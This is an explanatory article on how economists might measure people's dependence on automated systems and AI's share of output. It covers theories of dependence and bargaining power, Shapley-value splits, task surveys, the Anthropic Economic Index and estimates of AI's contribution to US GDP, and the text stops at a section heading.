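# Measuring Human Economic Self-Sufficiency and Dependence on Automated Systems

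## What do self-sufficiency and dependence mean in economics?

Economic self-sufficiency is the ability of a person or population to meet its needs through its own work, skills and assets. Economists have mostly discussed it in connection with trade, since a country that grows its own grain loses less in a blockade than one that imports it. Automated systems raise the same concern in a new form. An automated system ("machine" for short) is a device, program or AI model that does productive work with little or no human action at each step, such as a power loom or a language model that writes software. As machines take over more of the work, people may find it harder to earn a living, forget how to do the work themselves, or find that nobody needs their labour any more, and any of these can happen without the others.

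*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small, steady improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power. People influence the economy partly through their labour and spending. The paper puts labour's share of income at about 60%, and consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP. If AI replaces human labour, people lose part of that influence. The paper therefore proposes that "we should also measure AI share of GDP", as a category distinct from both labour and capital. *Tracking AI Influence*, a personal website, takes up the general idea of tracking by gathering indicators of AI's role in economic, cultural and social life. It is much less clear whether AI's share of GDP would rise and fall with human dependence, and this depends first on what GDP counts.

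### GDP, value added and the two kinds of income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. To avoid double counting, statisticians add up value added, which is the value of what each producer sells minus the goods and services it buys in. Suppose a bakery sells bread for $100,000 and spends $60,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies. Its value added is $40,000. If $28,000 of that goes to the staff as labour income, labour's share is 70%. The remaining $12,000 is, taxes aside, capital income, which goes to the owners and pays for wear on the ovens. On a family farm, the same people own the business and do the work, so statisticians have to estimate how much of their income is labour income and how much is capital income.

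Suppose the bakery now pays $2,000 a year for an AI service that plans its orders. The payment counts as a purchase, so it is subtracted from the bakery's value added and counted in the AI company's sales. The AI company's own value added is divided between engineers' pay and owners' profit. Neither firm's books have a line for the AI, and the money always ends up with a person or an institution. This makes the proposed AI share an unusual quantity, because it would record what produced the output rather than who receives the income, as labour's share does.

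Economists do not agree on where AI belongs in the older scheme either. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats it first as "synthetic labor", which performs productive tasks directly, and then as a form of human capital, meaning the skills and knowledge that raise a worker's productivity and pay. On the second view, part of the gain from AI goes to people who learn to use it well and is recorded as wages. Labour income could then grow as AI's role grows, at least for those workers.

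*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also points out that GDP measures market production, not welfare. An economy with very advanced AI could achieve extraordinary productivity while ownership became more concentrated and workers lost bargaining power. The same capabilities could instead reduce necessary labour and expand health care and education. Output might be similar in both cases.

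The last term, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a 1% change in their relative price, at constant output. If machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 5% more machine time for each hour of labour, the elasticity is about 0.5. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as ordinary trucks and drivers do, and losing either one stops the work. When it is high, a firm can lose much of one input and carry on with the other.

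### Four senses of self-sufficiency

In everyday speech, a self-sufficient person may be someone who earns a wage, someone who lives on savings, or someone who could survive in the woods. The first is self-sufficient in income, living by their own work. The second is self-sufficient in ownership, living on what their assets bring in. The third is self-sufficient in production, able to make necessities without automated systems. A fourth idea, often grouped with these three, is that other people need what the person does, so the person can bargain with them. Four simplified cases show how much these senses differ.

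| | Lives by own work | Lives on own assets | Can produce necessities without machines | Others need their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence farmer | Yes | Partly (land, seed, tools) | Largely | Hardly |
| Salaried programmer who relies on AI | Yes | Little | No | Yes, while no cheaper substitute exists |
| Shareholder who does not work | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recipient of state payments | No | No | Usually not | No |

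The farmer comes closest to the popular picture of independence, and is probably the poorest of the four. One failed harvest can mean hunger. Hardly anyone outside the household would lose anything if the farmer stopped working, so the farmer can't bargain by threatening to stop.

The programmer is in almost the opposite position. A machine may write much of the code, yet an employer pays for the programmer's work and would have to find a replacement if the programmer left. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects to many proposed indicators on the grounds that people who use AI to write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered, and that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. A reader of the post added the example of the piano, which lets a composer do things that the unaided voice cannot. Two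 programmers with identical AI use could also differ in how much they depend on it. One might understand the code and work at half speed without the machine, while the other approves whatever appears on the screen and could not continue at all. Any measure of the machine's share of their output would be the same for both.

The shareholder receives dividends because courts uphold the title to the shares and because people or machines keep the company producing. The company needs capital, but it does not need this particular owner, who could sell the shares to a stranger without interrupting production. A state pension or benefit, by contrast, is a transfer from income that others have produced, and it adds nothing to GDP by itself. The recipient's security depends on law and politics, though a retired carpenter who draws a pension may still be able to build a house, which is why the table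 has "usually not" in that row.

These cases show a problem with using machines' share of output as a warning sign. Machines account for almost none of the farmer's output and much of the programmer's, but the programmer has more bargaining power. The farmer is better able to manage without machines, so no single number could rank the four people correctly on both counts.

### Dependence as the cost of doing without

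*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) responded to a 1970s dispute among political scientists over the word "dependence", but the distinction it draws is useful well beyond world politics. Baldwin found two meanings in several centuries of ordinary and scholarly use. In the first, a thing depends on another if it changes when the other changes. In the second, a party depends on something that meets a need and would be hard to do without. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made the corresponding distinction between "sensitivity" and "vulnerability". Baldwin argued that only the second should be called dependence. Caviar prices in the United States may follow prices abroad, but Americans could easily do without caviar. They do depend on oil, because they would have trouble heating their houses and running their cars without it.

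The economist Albert Hirschman defined this second meaning precisely in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He observed that a country's total gain from trade equals the impoverishment it would suffer if the trade stopped, so the gain is also a measure of its dependence. Likewise, people depend more on machines the more good the machines do compared with the next best way of getting the work done, so dependence in this sense is not evidence of harm.

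The sociologist Richard Emerson reached a similar idea from the study of small groups. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), one party depends more on another when it cares more about the goals the other can help it reach, and less when those goals are more available elsewhere. The expense and difficulty of using the alternatives also matter. An employee with other job offers close to home depends less on their present employer. Baldwin illustrates the test by asking whether you would feel dependent on any one of ten drugstores within walking distance, or on the only one within fifty miles.

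Applied to automated systems, dependence on machines is how much people would lose if the machines were gone, after they had turned to the best substitutes available. As a fraction,

dependence = (what people have with the machines − what they have without them, after adapting) ÷ what they have with the machines.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients a week and uses software to take notes. Without the software, its doctors would write notes by hand and treat 92 patients, a loss of 8%. A second clinic also treats 100 patients a week, but it uses software to read scans and has no radiologist within reach. Without the software, it would treat only 55, a loss of 45%, though the two clinics may pay the same for their software. The time available to adjust also matters, because a substitute who needs two years of training can't replace the software next week.

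By this definition, a share of output is an incomplete measure of dependence. Baldwin separates dependence from "openness", the ratio of a country's foreign trade to its national product, and allows researchers to substitute one for the other only with suitable qualifications. An AI share of GDP is similar to openness. It would measure the volume of dealings with machines, which can overstate or understate dependence on them. Baldwin quotes the economist Richard Cooper, who explains that when a country can easily replace foreign production with its own, each dollar of trade is worth correspondingly less to it. For example, a country can trade a great deal in goods that it could make at home for a little more money.

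*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives rough figures for how one state's leverage over another depends on its control of a vital input. At 95% control, the target country has almost no alternatives, but at 85% it has meaningful options and the leverage falls quickly. For a medium-sized economy, a rival supplier with even a 10% share is enough to blunt much of the pressure, so the paper describes observers who take comfort from China's small part in world finance as "correct about market shares but wrong about power". Its example is Russia, which built up its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese ones. This helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Because the argument concerns deliberate coercion, it applies better to a company or state that might withhold AI services than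 to an accidental breakdown. It still suggests that the small part of a task that people do without the machine may matter far more than its size implies.

### Who depends on whom

Dependence can run both ways. Baldwin retells a story from the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaking boat, far from shore, one of whom must row while the other bails. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that then both will drown. In economic terms the elasticity of substitution between rowing and bailing is zero. Emerson gives the general rule in a pair of equations:

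P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B),

where P is power and D is dependence. The power of each party equals the other's dependence on it. When the two are equal they do not cancel out, since each side still has a strong hold on the other. Trouble comes when one of them shrinks.

Emerson's account of dependence applies to people and machines with a qualification, because it assumes parties with goals and a machine such as a loom has none. Machines depend on people only in the sense that their output would fall if people stopped supplying fuel, repairs, instructions and spare parts. The owner would bear that loss. At present the owner of a data centre needs technicians and the technicians need wages, so each side depends substantially on the other. If machines become able to do the technicians' work, the owner will need the technicians less, but the technicians will need an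 income as much as before.

*Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes bargaining power as a function of the outside option, which is what a party can get without a deal, and notes that the parties can manipulate these options. Emerson lists four ways the weaker side can restore the balance: it can reduce its desire for what the stronger side provides, find another source, make the stronger side want more of what it offers in return, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives. Trade unions mainly do the last of these, because an employer who can replace any one worker cannot easily replace all of them at once. An automated system that does the same job gives the employer an alternative to the workers again.

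Emerson also describes a response in which the weaker party changes its values until the demands on it hurt less, which leaves the balance of power unchanged. This weakens a suggestion in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that people count as more disempowered if they report it, because people who have grown used to their dependence may not report it.

The answer also changes with the size of the group. Baldwin notes that a country can depend on trade without depending on any one trading partner. Similarly, a programmer may be able to switch quickly from one AI company to another and still be helpless if all of them shut down. A country that rents all its AI from abroad is exposed to a foreign government's decisions, unlike the country that hosts the data centres. Humanity as a whole has no foreign supplier, and its loss if every machine stopped would be the same whoever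 owned them. Individuals can be helpless where their society is not. Most city dwellers, for example, cannot grow food, but their countries have farmers.

### What changes when the other party is a machine

Nearly everyone depended on strangers long before computers existed. Baldwin credits Adam Smith with making clear that specialisation and exchange create dependence along with wealth, and Clayton and colleagues make the same observation about payment systems, information technology and AI. A surgeon is not in danger merely because she cannot grow her own food. This raises the question of why people who are content to depend on farmers should worry about depending on machines.

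Depending on machines differs from depending on farmers partly because farmers want surgery, so the surgeon has something to offer them. The surgeon has nothing to sell to a machine, which needs electricity and maintenance. People supply these for now, and how far machines could come to supply them for themselves is an open question. A machine's owner does want things, but may be able to get more and more of them from other machines. The surgeon could then keep getting potatoes only by owning shares, being supported by taxpayers or relying on goodwill, though this would not necessarily mean poverty. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose the means to look after themselves.

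Modern societies have relied on machines for a century or more, and a long failure of the electricity grid would already be a catastrophe. But the older machines needed drivers, operators and clerks at every step, and those people could strike, so the dependence was mutual as well as deep. Automation that removes the human action at each step reduces the need for these workers, while society remains dependent on the machines.

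Automation also affects skills differently from the division of labour among people. When people specialise, each gives up most trades, but someone still practises every trade and can teach it. A village whose blacksmith dies can send for another. When machines take over a whole occupation and the last people who practised it retire, there may be nobody left to teach it, and the skill is then lost to the whole country or to everyone, rather than only to the individuals who specialised in other work.

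## How can output be divided between people and machines?

Measuring the share of output that comes from machines requires a rule for dividing output between people and machines. This is easy when they work separately. If a robot packs 60 boxes a day and a worker at the next table packs 40, the robot's share is 60%. But most production is joint. Its output is like the area of a rectangular field, which depends on both length and width, so nobody can say how many square metres come from the length. Ayres (2003), writing about energy use in the United States, points out that production always needs energy and natural materials as well as labour and capital, even when the product is information. If the work stops whenever one of these is missing, no physical measurement can divide the product among them.

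### The farmer and the tractor

Suppose a farmer grows 10 sacks of grain a year with hand tools and 100 with a tractor, and the tractor produces none without a driver.

One way to measure what the farmer and the tractor each contribute is to remove one and see how much the harvest falls. Without the farmer, it falls from 100 sacks to zero, a loss of 100%. Without the tractor, it falls to 10, a loss of 90%. These losses add up to 190% because 90 of the sacks need both the farmer and the tractor, and each calculation counts those sacks in full. Both figures are correct as measures of dependence, but they can't be used as shares of output, which must add up to 100%.

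The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, assigns the farmer and the tractor contributions that add up to total output. The farmer's contribution is the average of what the farmer adds by arriving before the tractor and by arriving after it. The tractor's contribution is calculated the same way.

| Order of arrival | Farmer adds | Tractor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer, then tractor | 10 | 90 |
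| Tractor, then farmer | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

The result depends on how the analyst weights the two orders and lists the contributors. Giving the orders equal weight is a convention about fairness, which no measurement of the farm could confirm. If the analyst lists diesel fuel separately, and neither the tractor nor the fuel is any use without the other, the same 100 sacks divide into 40 for the farmer, 30 for the tractor and 30 for the fuel. The machine side's share rises from 45 to 60 sacks, although nothing on the farm has changed. An analyst who studies AI faces the same choice, since a model, the chips it runs on and the power supply could count as one contributor or as three.

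In a market, the division depends on whether tractors or drivers are scarcer. If many farmers want to drive and there are few tractors, a farmer will accept little more than the 10 sacks they could grow alone, and the tractor's owner keeps almost 90. If tractors are plentiful and drivers are scarce, owners compete for drivers and the rent falls towards the cost of keeping a tractor, so the farmer could keep nearly everything. One farmer and one owner who bargain as equals would split the 90 extra sacks evenly, leaving the farmer with 55 and the owner with 45, as under the Shapley value. In all these cases the harvest is 100 sacks and would fall to 10 if the tractor broke.

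Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* gives figures for farming with oxen. A strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand, and about 65 hours with a pair of oxen. In 400 hours he can therefore till one hectare alone or about six with the animals. The oxen's share of the larger output depends on how it is measured. Losing them would reduce his output by 84%, while the Shapley value assigns them 42%. They also supply some 94% of the muscle power, because a person sustains about 75 watts and a draft animal about 600.

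### What the market pays

Payments have a practical advantage over imaginary orders of arrival, because firms keep records of them. Under certain conditions they also divide output exactly. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. If production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input exactly doubles output, then

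output = (marginal product of labour × hours of labour) + (marginal product of machines × hours of machine time).

Suppose a factory uses 1,000 hours of labour, each adding $60 at the margin, and 2,000 hours of machine time, each adding $20. Its output is $60,000 + $40,000 = $100,000. Competition brings hourly wages and machine rental into line with these marginal products. If an extra hour of labour adds $60 but costs only $50, firms hire more people until the gap closes. Wages then come to 60% of output and machine rental to 40%, with nothing left over. These shares reflect the effect of small changes, so they do not show what would happen if all the workers left, when output might well fall to zero.

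When firms have market power, payments no longer match marginal products. If a firm can charge 25% more than its marginal cost, only $80 of every $100 in sales pays for labour and machine time. The other $20 is profit from having few competitors. An employer with little competition for workers can also pay $45 for an hour that adds $60, and the owner keeps the other $15. A statistician who treats everything except wages as the machines' contribution would credit both the $20 and the $15 to the machines, overstating what they produced.

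AI adds the problem of increasing returns. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) notes that a company can copy a trained model to serve more users at almost no extra cost. If 10% more of every input raises output by 12%, paying each input its marginal product would take 120% of output, which is more than the firm produces.

Economists who study growth already use payments as weights. *Total Factor Productivity in the Global Agricultural Economy* describes the standard method, which adds up the growth of land, labour, machines and materials, weighting each by its share of costs. Any output growth beyond this total is called total factor productivity. Farach and colleagues argue that AI's contribution mostly ends up in this remainder. If an AI assistant lets a team answer 30% more customer inquiries, the firm's figures may show only that the team has become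 more efficient. They propose counting "digital labor" as a separate factor of production, beside capital and human labour.

Listing AI separately would make it easier to see, but statisticians would still need to give it a weight, and a weight based on its share of costs depends on prices. If competition made AI services almost free, their weight would shrink even if they did the same work. Any estimate of AI's share of GDP that starts from what customers pay has this problem.

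### Counting tasks

Counting the tasks done by people and by machines doesn't require prices. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, with over 14 million workers in 22 industry clusters and 55 economies. The Forum asks employers what percentage of tasks people predominantly complete, what percentage technology predominantly completes, and what percentage the two complete in combination. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, an unofficial summary, employers reported 47% for people, 22% for technology and 30% for a combination. For 2030 they expected 33%, 34% and 33%.

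The combined tasks raise the same problem as the farmer and the tractor. Machines' share of tasks today is 22% if the combined tasks all count as human work, 37% if half of each counts as machine work, and 52% if they all do. The World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) made the forecast in its title when people did 71% of tasks. That forecast came true, by 52% to 47%, if the combined tasks count as machine work, but it failed, by 47% to 22%, if they are left out.

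The comparison is rougher still because the World Economic Forum worded its 2023 question differently, asking employers how much of the time spent on various tasks could not be automated and so fell to their human workforce. A share of working time can differ greatly from a share of tasks, so the editions do not form a single series. The human share can also fall while people continue to do the work with more help from technology. *Automation’s effects on healthcare jobs by 2030*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the proportion of healthcare tasks done mainly by people should drop from about half in 2025 to 34% in 2030. Automation accounts for 54% of that expected drop, and technology that assists staff accounts for the rest.

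Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sorts conversations into five types in its Economic Index. Two count as automation: "directive" conversations, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user asks for corrections. The other three, working through a task together, checking work and learning, count as augmentation. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) kept this definition but gave no overall split. The latest split comes from the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), which sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February across the Claude.ai website and the API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, up from 52% in November 2025, which leaves a little under half for automation.

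That does not mean that machines do nearly half of anyone's work. The Index leaves out all work done without Claude, and in February 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and another 12% were coursework. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software through the API also use it differently. In September 2025 Anthropic put automation at 77% of their uses, against about 50% on the website. By February 2026 the API figure had dropped sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. What counts as one task is also inconsistent in the API data, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, breaks a job into many small requests and the Index labels each one as a distinct task.

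Counting finished products also doesn't measure the human effort behind each one, which can vary widely even for the same kind of product. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Counting hours instead of conversations can credit machines with most of the work even when its pace depends on people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the AI agents staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, which would put the machine share at about 86%. Yet human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An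 army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. Anthropic sells the agents and has reorganised its work around them, so it is not a typical employer.

### What machines could do

Researchers and governments often rely on exposure scores, which are easy to mistake for task counts. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study led by a team at OpenAI. Human and AI judges assessed whether a language model would cut the time for each task in a US government database of occupations by at least half without lowering quality. The study estimated that 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

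Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Exposure Scores* that these scores measure technical feasibility. A task counts as exposed even if no employer has bought the software. It also counts if a person still does it but the software halves the time it takes, so an exposure of 50% does not mean that machines could do half the job alone. Adding up the scores across the economy would therefore not give machines' present share of output or a forecast of it.

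The ratings also depend on which model produces them. Lund and colleagues describe a replication that applied the same rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and work that mixes thinking with physical effort, which are hard to divide into separate tasks. Another difficulty is that tasks come in sequences. If an AI system can do three consecutive steps, a firm may automate all three and build a new job from the rest, but if those steps are scattered through the day, they might stay with the worker.

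Anthropic's June 2026 edition compares the tasks AI could do with the tasks people give it. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the sample does not represent the general population. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic had observed Claude doing in their occupations, but a smaller share than the theoretical scores implied. All three measures are percentages of tasks, so readers could easily confuse them if they are quoted without definitions.

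Even a reliable exposure score would be a poor guide to who will struggle to support themselves. According to research that Lund and colleagues cite, highly exposed occupations in the United States tend to employ people with savings, transferable skills and good contacts. These workers may have more tasks that machines could do, but still find it easier than others to support themselves.

### The labour inside the machine

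So far the tractor has counted as a machine and the farmer as the only person involved, but people also mined the ore, built the tractor and refined the diesel. Direct accounting excludes their work and credits all 45 sacks to the tractor. Supply-chain accounting traces the 45 sacks back to whoever made the tractor and its fuel. Carbon accounting offers a similar choice between counting a factory's own emissions and counting those from everything it buys.

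Suppose people's work accounts for 60% of what goes into the tractor and its fuel, and other machines account for 40%. Of the tractor's 45 sacks, 27 are now credited to workers in factories and refineries and 18 to their machines. People also helped to build those machines, so dividing the 18 sacks in the same way leaves 7.2 credited to machines, and a third division leaves 2.9. If people have a part in making every machine, the machine share shrinks towards zero as the analyst repeats the division. It can only stay large if some machines are made by other machines with hardly any human work.

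A published machine share therefore means little without a statement of where the tracing stops. For AI, the stopping point could make a large difference. Lund and colleagues note that the US occupational database has no separate category for data workers, who prepare training data for AI models and often live in poorer countries. If people in Nairobi had labelled a chatbot's training data, supply-chain accounting would credit them with part of what the chatbot produces in Ohio, while direct accounting would credit it all to the machine.

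The best method for studying dependence depends on the question. Direct accounting comes closer to describing the farmer's problem, because the farm loses 90 sacks if the tractor breaks down, no matter who built it. Finding out whether the world still needs human workers requires tracing labour back through the supply chain. Past and present labour should be separated there, because the people who supply fuel and spare parts can withdraw their work from this year's harvest, unlike those who assembled the tractor thirty years ago.

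### Machine power since 1850

The share of physical work done by machines has already risen over a long period. According to *Technology*, a set of college teaching notes, preindustrial sources still supplied over 80% of the energy used for work in the United States in 1850. *Technology* puts the total capacity of the country's people, work animals, engines and sailing ships at under 10 million horsepower that year and more than 35 billion in modern times, a 350-fold increase per person.

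The best continuous figures cover manufacturing. *Measures of Change in Mechanization* (Jerome, 1934) used the US census to track the rated horsepower of factory equipment per wage earner. *Power in manufacturing* (Atack and Bateman) gives almost the same values for the early decades. If each worker could sustain 75 watts, Jerome's ratios imply the machine shares below.

| Year | Horsepower per wage earner | Machine share of power capacity | Wage earners (1919 = 100) |
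|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 1.14 | 92% | 20 |
| 1899 | 2.05 | 95% | 52 |
| 1919 | 3.24 | 97% | 100 |
| 1929 | 4.86 | 98% | 98 |

The figures for 1869 and 1899 include small hand workshops, while the later ones cover only factories, but Jerome linked the periods so that the index of wage earners allows for the change. Rated capacity also differs from the power that factories actually used. Even so, machines clearly had more than nine-tenths of the physical power in manufacturing by 1869, and the number of wage earners grew almost fivefold over the next sixty years. Factories still needed people to guide, feed and repair the machines. The pattern changed only in the 1920s, when horsepower rose by 47% and the number of wage earners fell by about 2%.

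A share that starts at 92% has little room to rise, so it barely changes when power per worker increases fourfold. Jerome also doubted that horsepower was the right thing to count. In 1929 a cotton mill had 5.28 horsepower per worker and an ice plant 33.47, although more than four-fifths of cotton workers tended machines or helped those who did. Some improvements saved labour while using less power. Jerome considered counting output from machines, workers at machines, or labour's share of costs, and found that these measures could also give different results. For example, a quarter of the workers in an industry might make three-quarters of its product with good machines while everyone else worked by hand. Jerome concluded that "there is no adequate single quantitative measure" of the substitution of machines for human effort.

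Later research supports Jerome's caution. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) studied a US government survey from the 1890s that compared hand and machine production of the same goods, operation by operation. About half of the operations in machine production used steam or other inanimate power. The use of that power explained between a quarter and a third of machine production's productivity advantage, and the finer division of labour and high-volume production also contributed. In another paper on the survey, Atack, Margo and Rhode found that powered machinery reduced the skill that jobs required, but accounted for only 7 to 15% of the deskilling, less than the division of labour did. Anyone who measured the role of machines by counting mechanised operations would have attributed to them productivity gains and losses of skill that came partly from the way managers organised people.

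The number of people on American farms did fall after peaking in 1916, when 32.5 million people, or 31.9% of the US population, lived on farms (Pardey and Alston, 2021, *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*). Visualizing Energy estimates that about a fifth of US farmland went to feeding working animals in 1910. Tractors freed that land for other uses, but they also left farmers with fewer trained animals and less feed land to fall back on if the tractors ever stopped.

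## How large is AI's share of output, and why does the answer depend on prices?

Jerome could count horsepower, but no comparable unit exists for the work of a language model, so an estimate of AI's share of output has to start from money. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI contributed $250.7 billion to the US economy in 2025, less than 1% of GDP. Using the same data, it values that output at $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of the whole US economy.

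### AI as an island

The official accounts do not give AI's share of output directly. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), staff of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, explain that the bureau's production tables have no category solely for AI, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade. Spending on AI is recorded with other spending on chips, software, research and computer services.

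Korinek and McKelvey get around this by imagining that every data centre and AI research lab is on a single island. The island buys electricity and labour from the mainland, where people live, and sells AI services to it. The island's GDP, like any country's, is the value of its final products minus its imports. They call this AI GDP, meaning the value that comes from AI computation rather than human brainpower.

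The island produces new AI models and services such as a chatbot's answers. Training a model counts as investment because the finished model keeps producing for as long as people use it, and national accounts already treat research and development this way. Chips and data centres come from the mainland, so they are added as investment and subtracted as imports, leaving the island's GDP unchanged. The data centre construction boom, the part of AI most visible in ordinary GDP, therefore adds nothing to AI GDP until the machines start running.

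Unlike a real country, the island has no residents, so all of its income goes to the mainland, mainly to the owners of the chips, data centres and models.

### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey start with electricity because, for a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to the power used. They take projections of data-centre power use from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, and work out how many hours each type of chip could run on that power. They then multiply the hours by the lowest contract price for renting that type. By this method, US spending on AI computing was $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. Many companies own their chips and pay no rent, so these figures are partly imputed, like the rent that statisticians estimate for people who own their homes. As a check, they made a separate estimate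 from worldwide chip sales. It grew faster than the US estimate in 2024, by 291% against 145%, but the gap narrowed in 2025, to 166% against 142%.

Hardly any data exist on how much of this computing goes to training models and how much to inference, which is running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey assume half each. They value training at its computing cost and assume that customers pay 1.5 times the computing cost of inference. The markup covers the return on the model and the software around it. They then subtract the costs of electricity, data-centre staff and the engineers who run the services, whose pay they provisionally set at 10% of inference costs. The table compares their results with official GDP, from *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

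| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| US GDP | 27,812 | 29,298 | 30,762 |
| AI GDP as a share of US GDP | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.8% |

The 2025 figure is close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. BEA (2026) reopened its GDP estimates for 2021 to early 2026 in September, but the 2025 estimate would have to fall by almost a fifth for the share to reach 1%.

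AI GDP in 2025 would also be under 1% of GDP under several other guesses about inference's share of computing and the size of the markup. It would be about $268 billion if inference took 70% of computing, and about $233 billion if it took 30%. The markup makes more difference. The total is $196 billion with no markup and $306 billion if customers pay twice the cost of computing.

### The same output at 2023 prices

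Spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold each year, but a dollar also bought far more. To compare output across years, statisticians need a price index that tracks a product of constant quality. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, gives the example of a computer with standard 2005 features, whose price had fallen by three-quarters by 2018, although few people would have wanted it by then.

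For AI services, Korinek and McKelvey track the price per token (a fragment of a word) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. They sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and follow the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. A new top tier joins the index only in its second month, so that its arrival doesn't look like a price change. By this measure, the price of a token at constant performance falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens. But models also write answers about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer falls roughly 16-fold, or 94%. Spending grew 2.4-fold while prices fell 16-fold, which implies that the output of AI services grew about 39-fold.

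The adjustment for training is different. Each year, physical computing capacity tripled and better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about two-thirds, which together raised training output almost ninefold. In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey name algorithmic progress as the largest source of growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips.

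After subtracting electricity and labour, which grew more slowly, Korinek and McKelvey find that real AI GDP rose about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, or 744-fold over the two years. Multiplying the 2023 figure of $41.9 billion by 744 gives $31.2 trillion, so the AI output valued at $250.7 billion in 2025 would have cost about 124 times as much at 2023 prices. Hardly anyone would have bought it at those prices. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI would not have spent $124,000 for the same service.

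### Why the larger figure is not a share

Suppose an economy produces only bread and AI answers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 99 loaves at $1 | 99 loaves at $1 |
| AI | 1 answer at $1 | 100 answers at $0.02 |
| AI's share at each year's own prices | 1% | 2% |
| AI's share at year 1 prices | 1% | 50% |
| AI's share at year 2 prices | 0.02% | 2% |

AI makes up 2% of the second year's output or half of it, depending on whose prices the statistician uses. Total output grows by 99% at the old prices and by 2% at the new ones. BEA and Korinek and McKelvey use a compromise called a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors:

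√(1.99 × 1.02) ≈ 1.42.

Real GDP in the second year is therefore $142 in first-year dollars. But measured separately, bread comes to $99 and AI to $100. Because these add up to $199, more than the total, dividing AI's $100 by $142 would give a meaningless share of 70%. Over longer periods, statisticians chain many such yearly steps together, and the mismatch can grow with each one.

Official GDP has the same problem on a smaller scale. For 2025, BEA (2026) lists a residual of minus $209 billion between real GDP and the sum of its parts. It warns that where a component's relative price changes fast, chained dollars "should not be used to measure the component's relative importance". AI is an extreme case. US GDP in 2025 was about $29.2 trillion at 2023 prices, based on official growth of 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. AI GDP would be 107% of that total, even though the total includes AI.

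Korinek and McKelvey use the series to measure growth and do not divide it by GDP. Their upper bound for its effect on the wider economy is much smaller. If every improvement in AI's quality had passed straight into final products, real GDP would have been higher by about 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The effect is modest because people spend little on AI, and a chained index weights AI's growth by that spending.

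Even as a measure of growth, the series has weaknesses that Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge. Benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to economic value, and people often use powerful models for tasks that are simple or have little benefit. Conversable Economist adds that beyond some point, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Profit margins are also a problem, because the spending figures come from the cost of computing while the price index comes from what customers pay. If AI companies have been cutting their margins to win customers, part of the fall in prices comes from those cuts, and the method overstates output growth. These doubts apply much more to the 27-fold growth than to the tripling of physical computing capacity.

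### How a share can shrink while use grows

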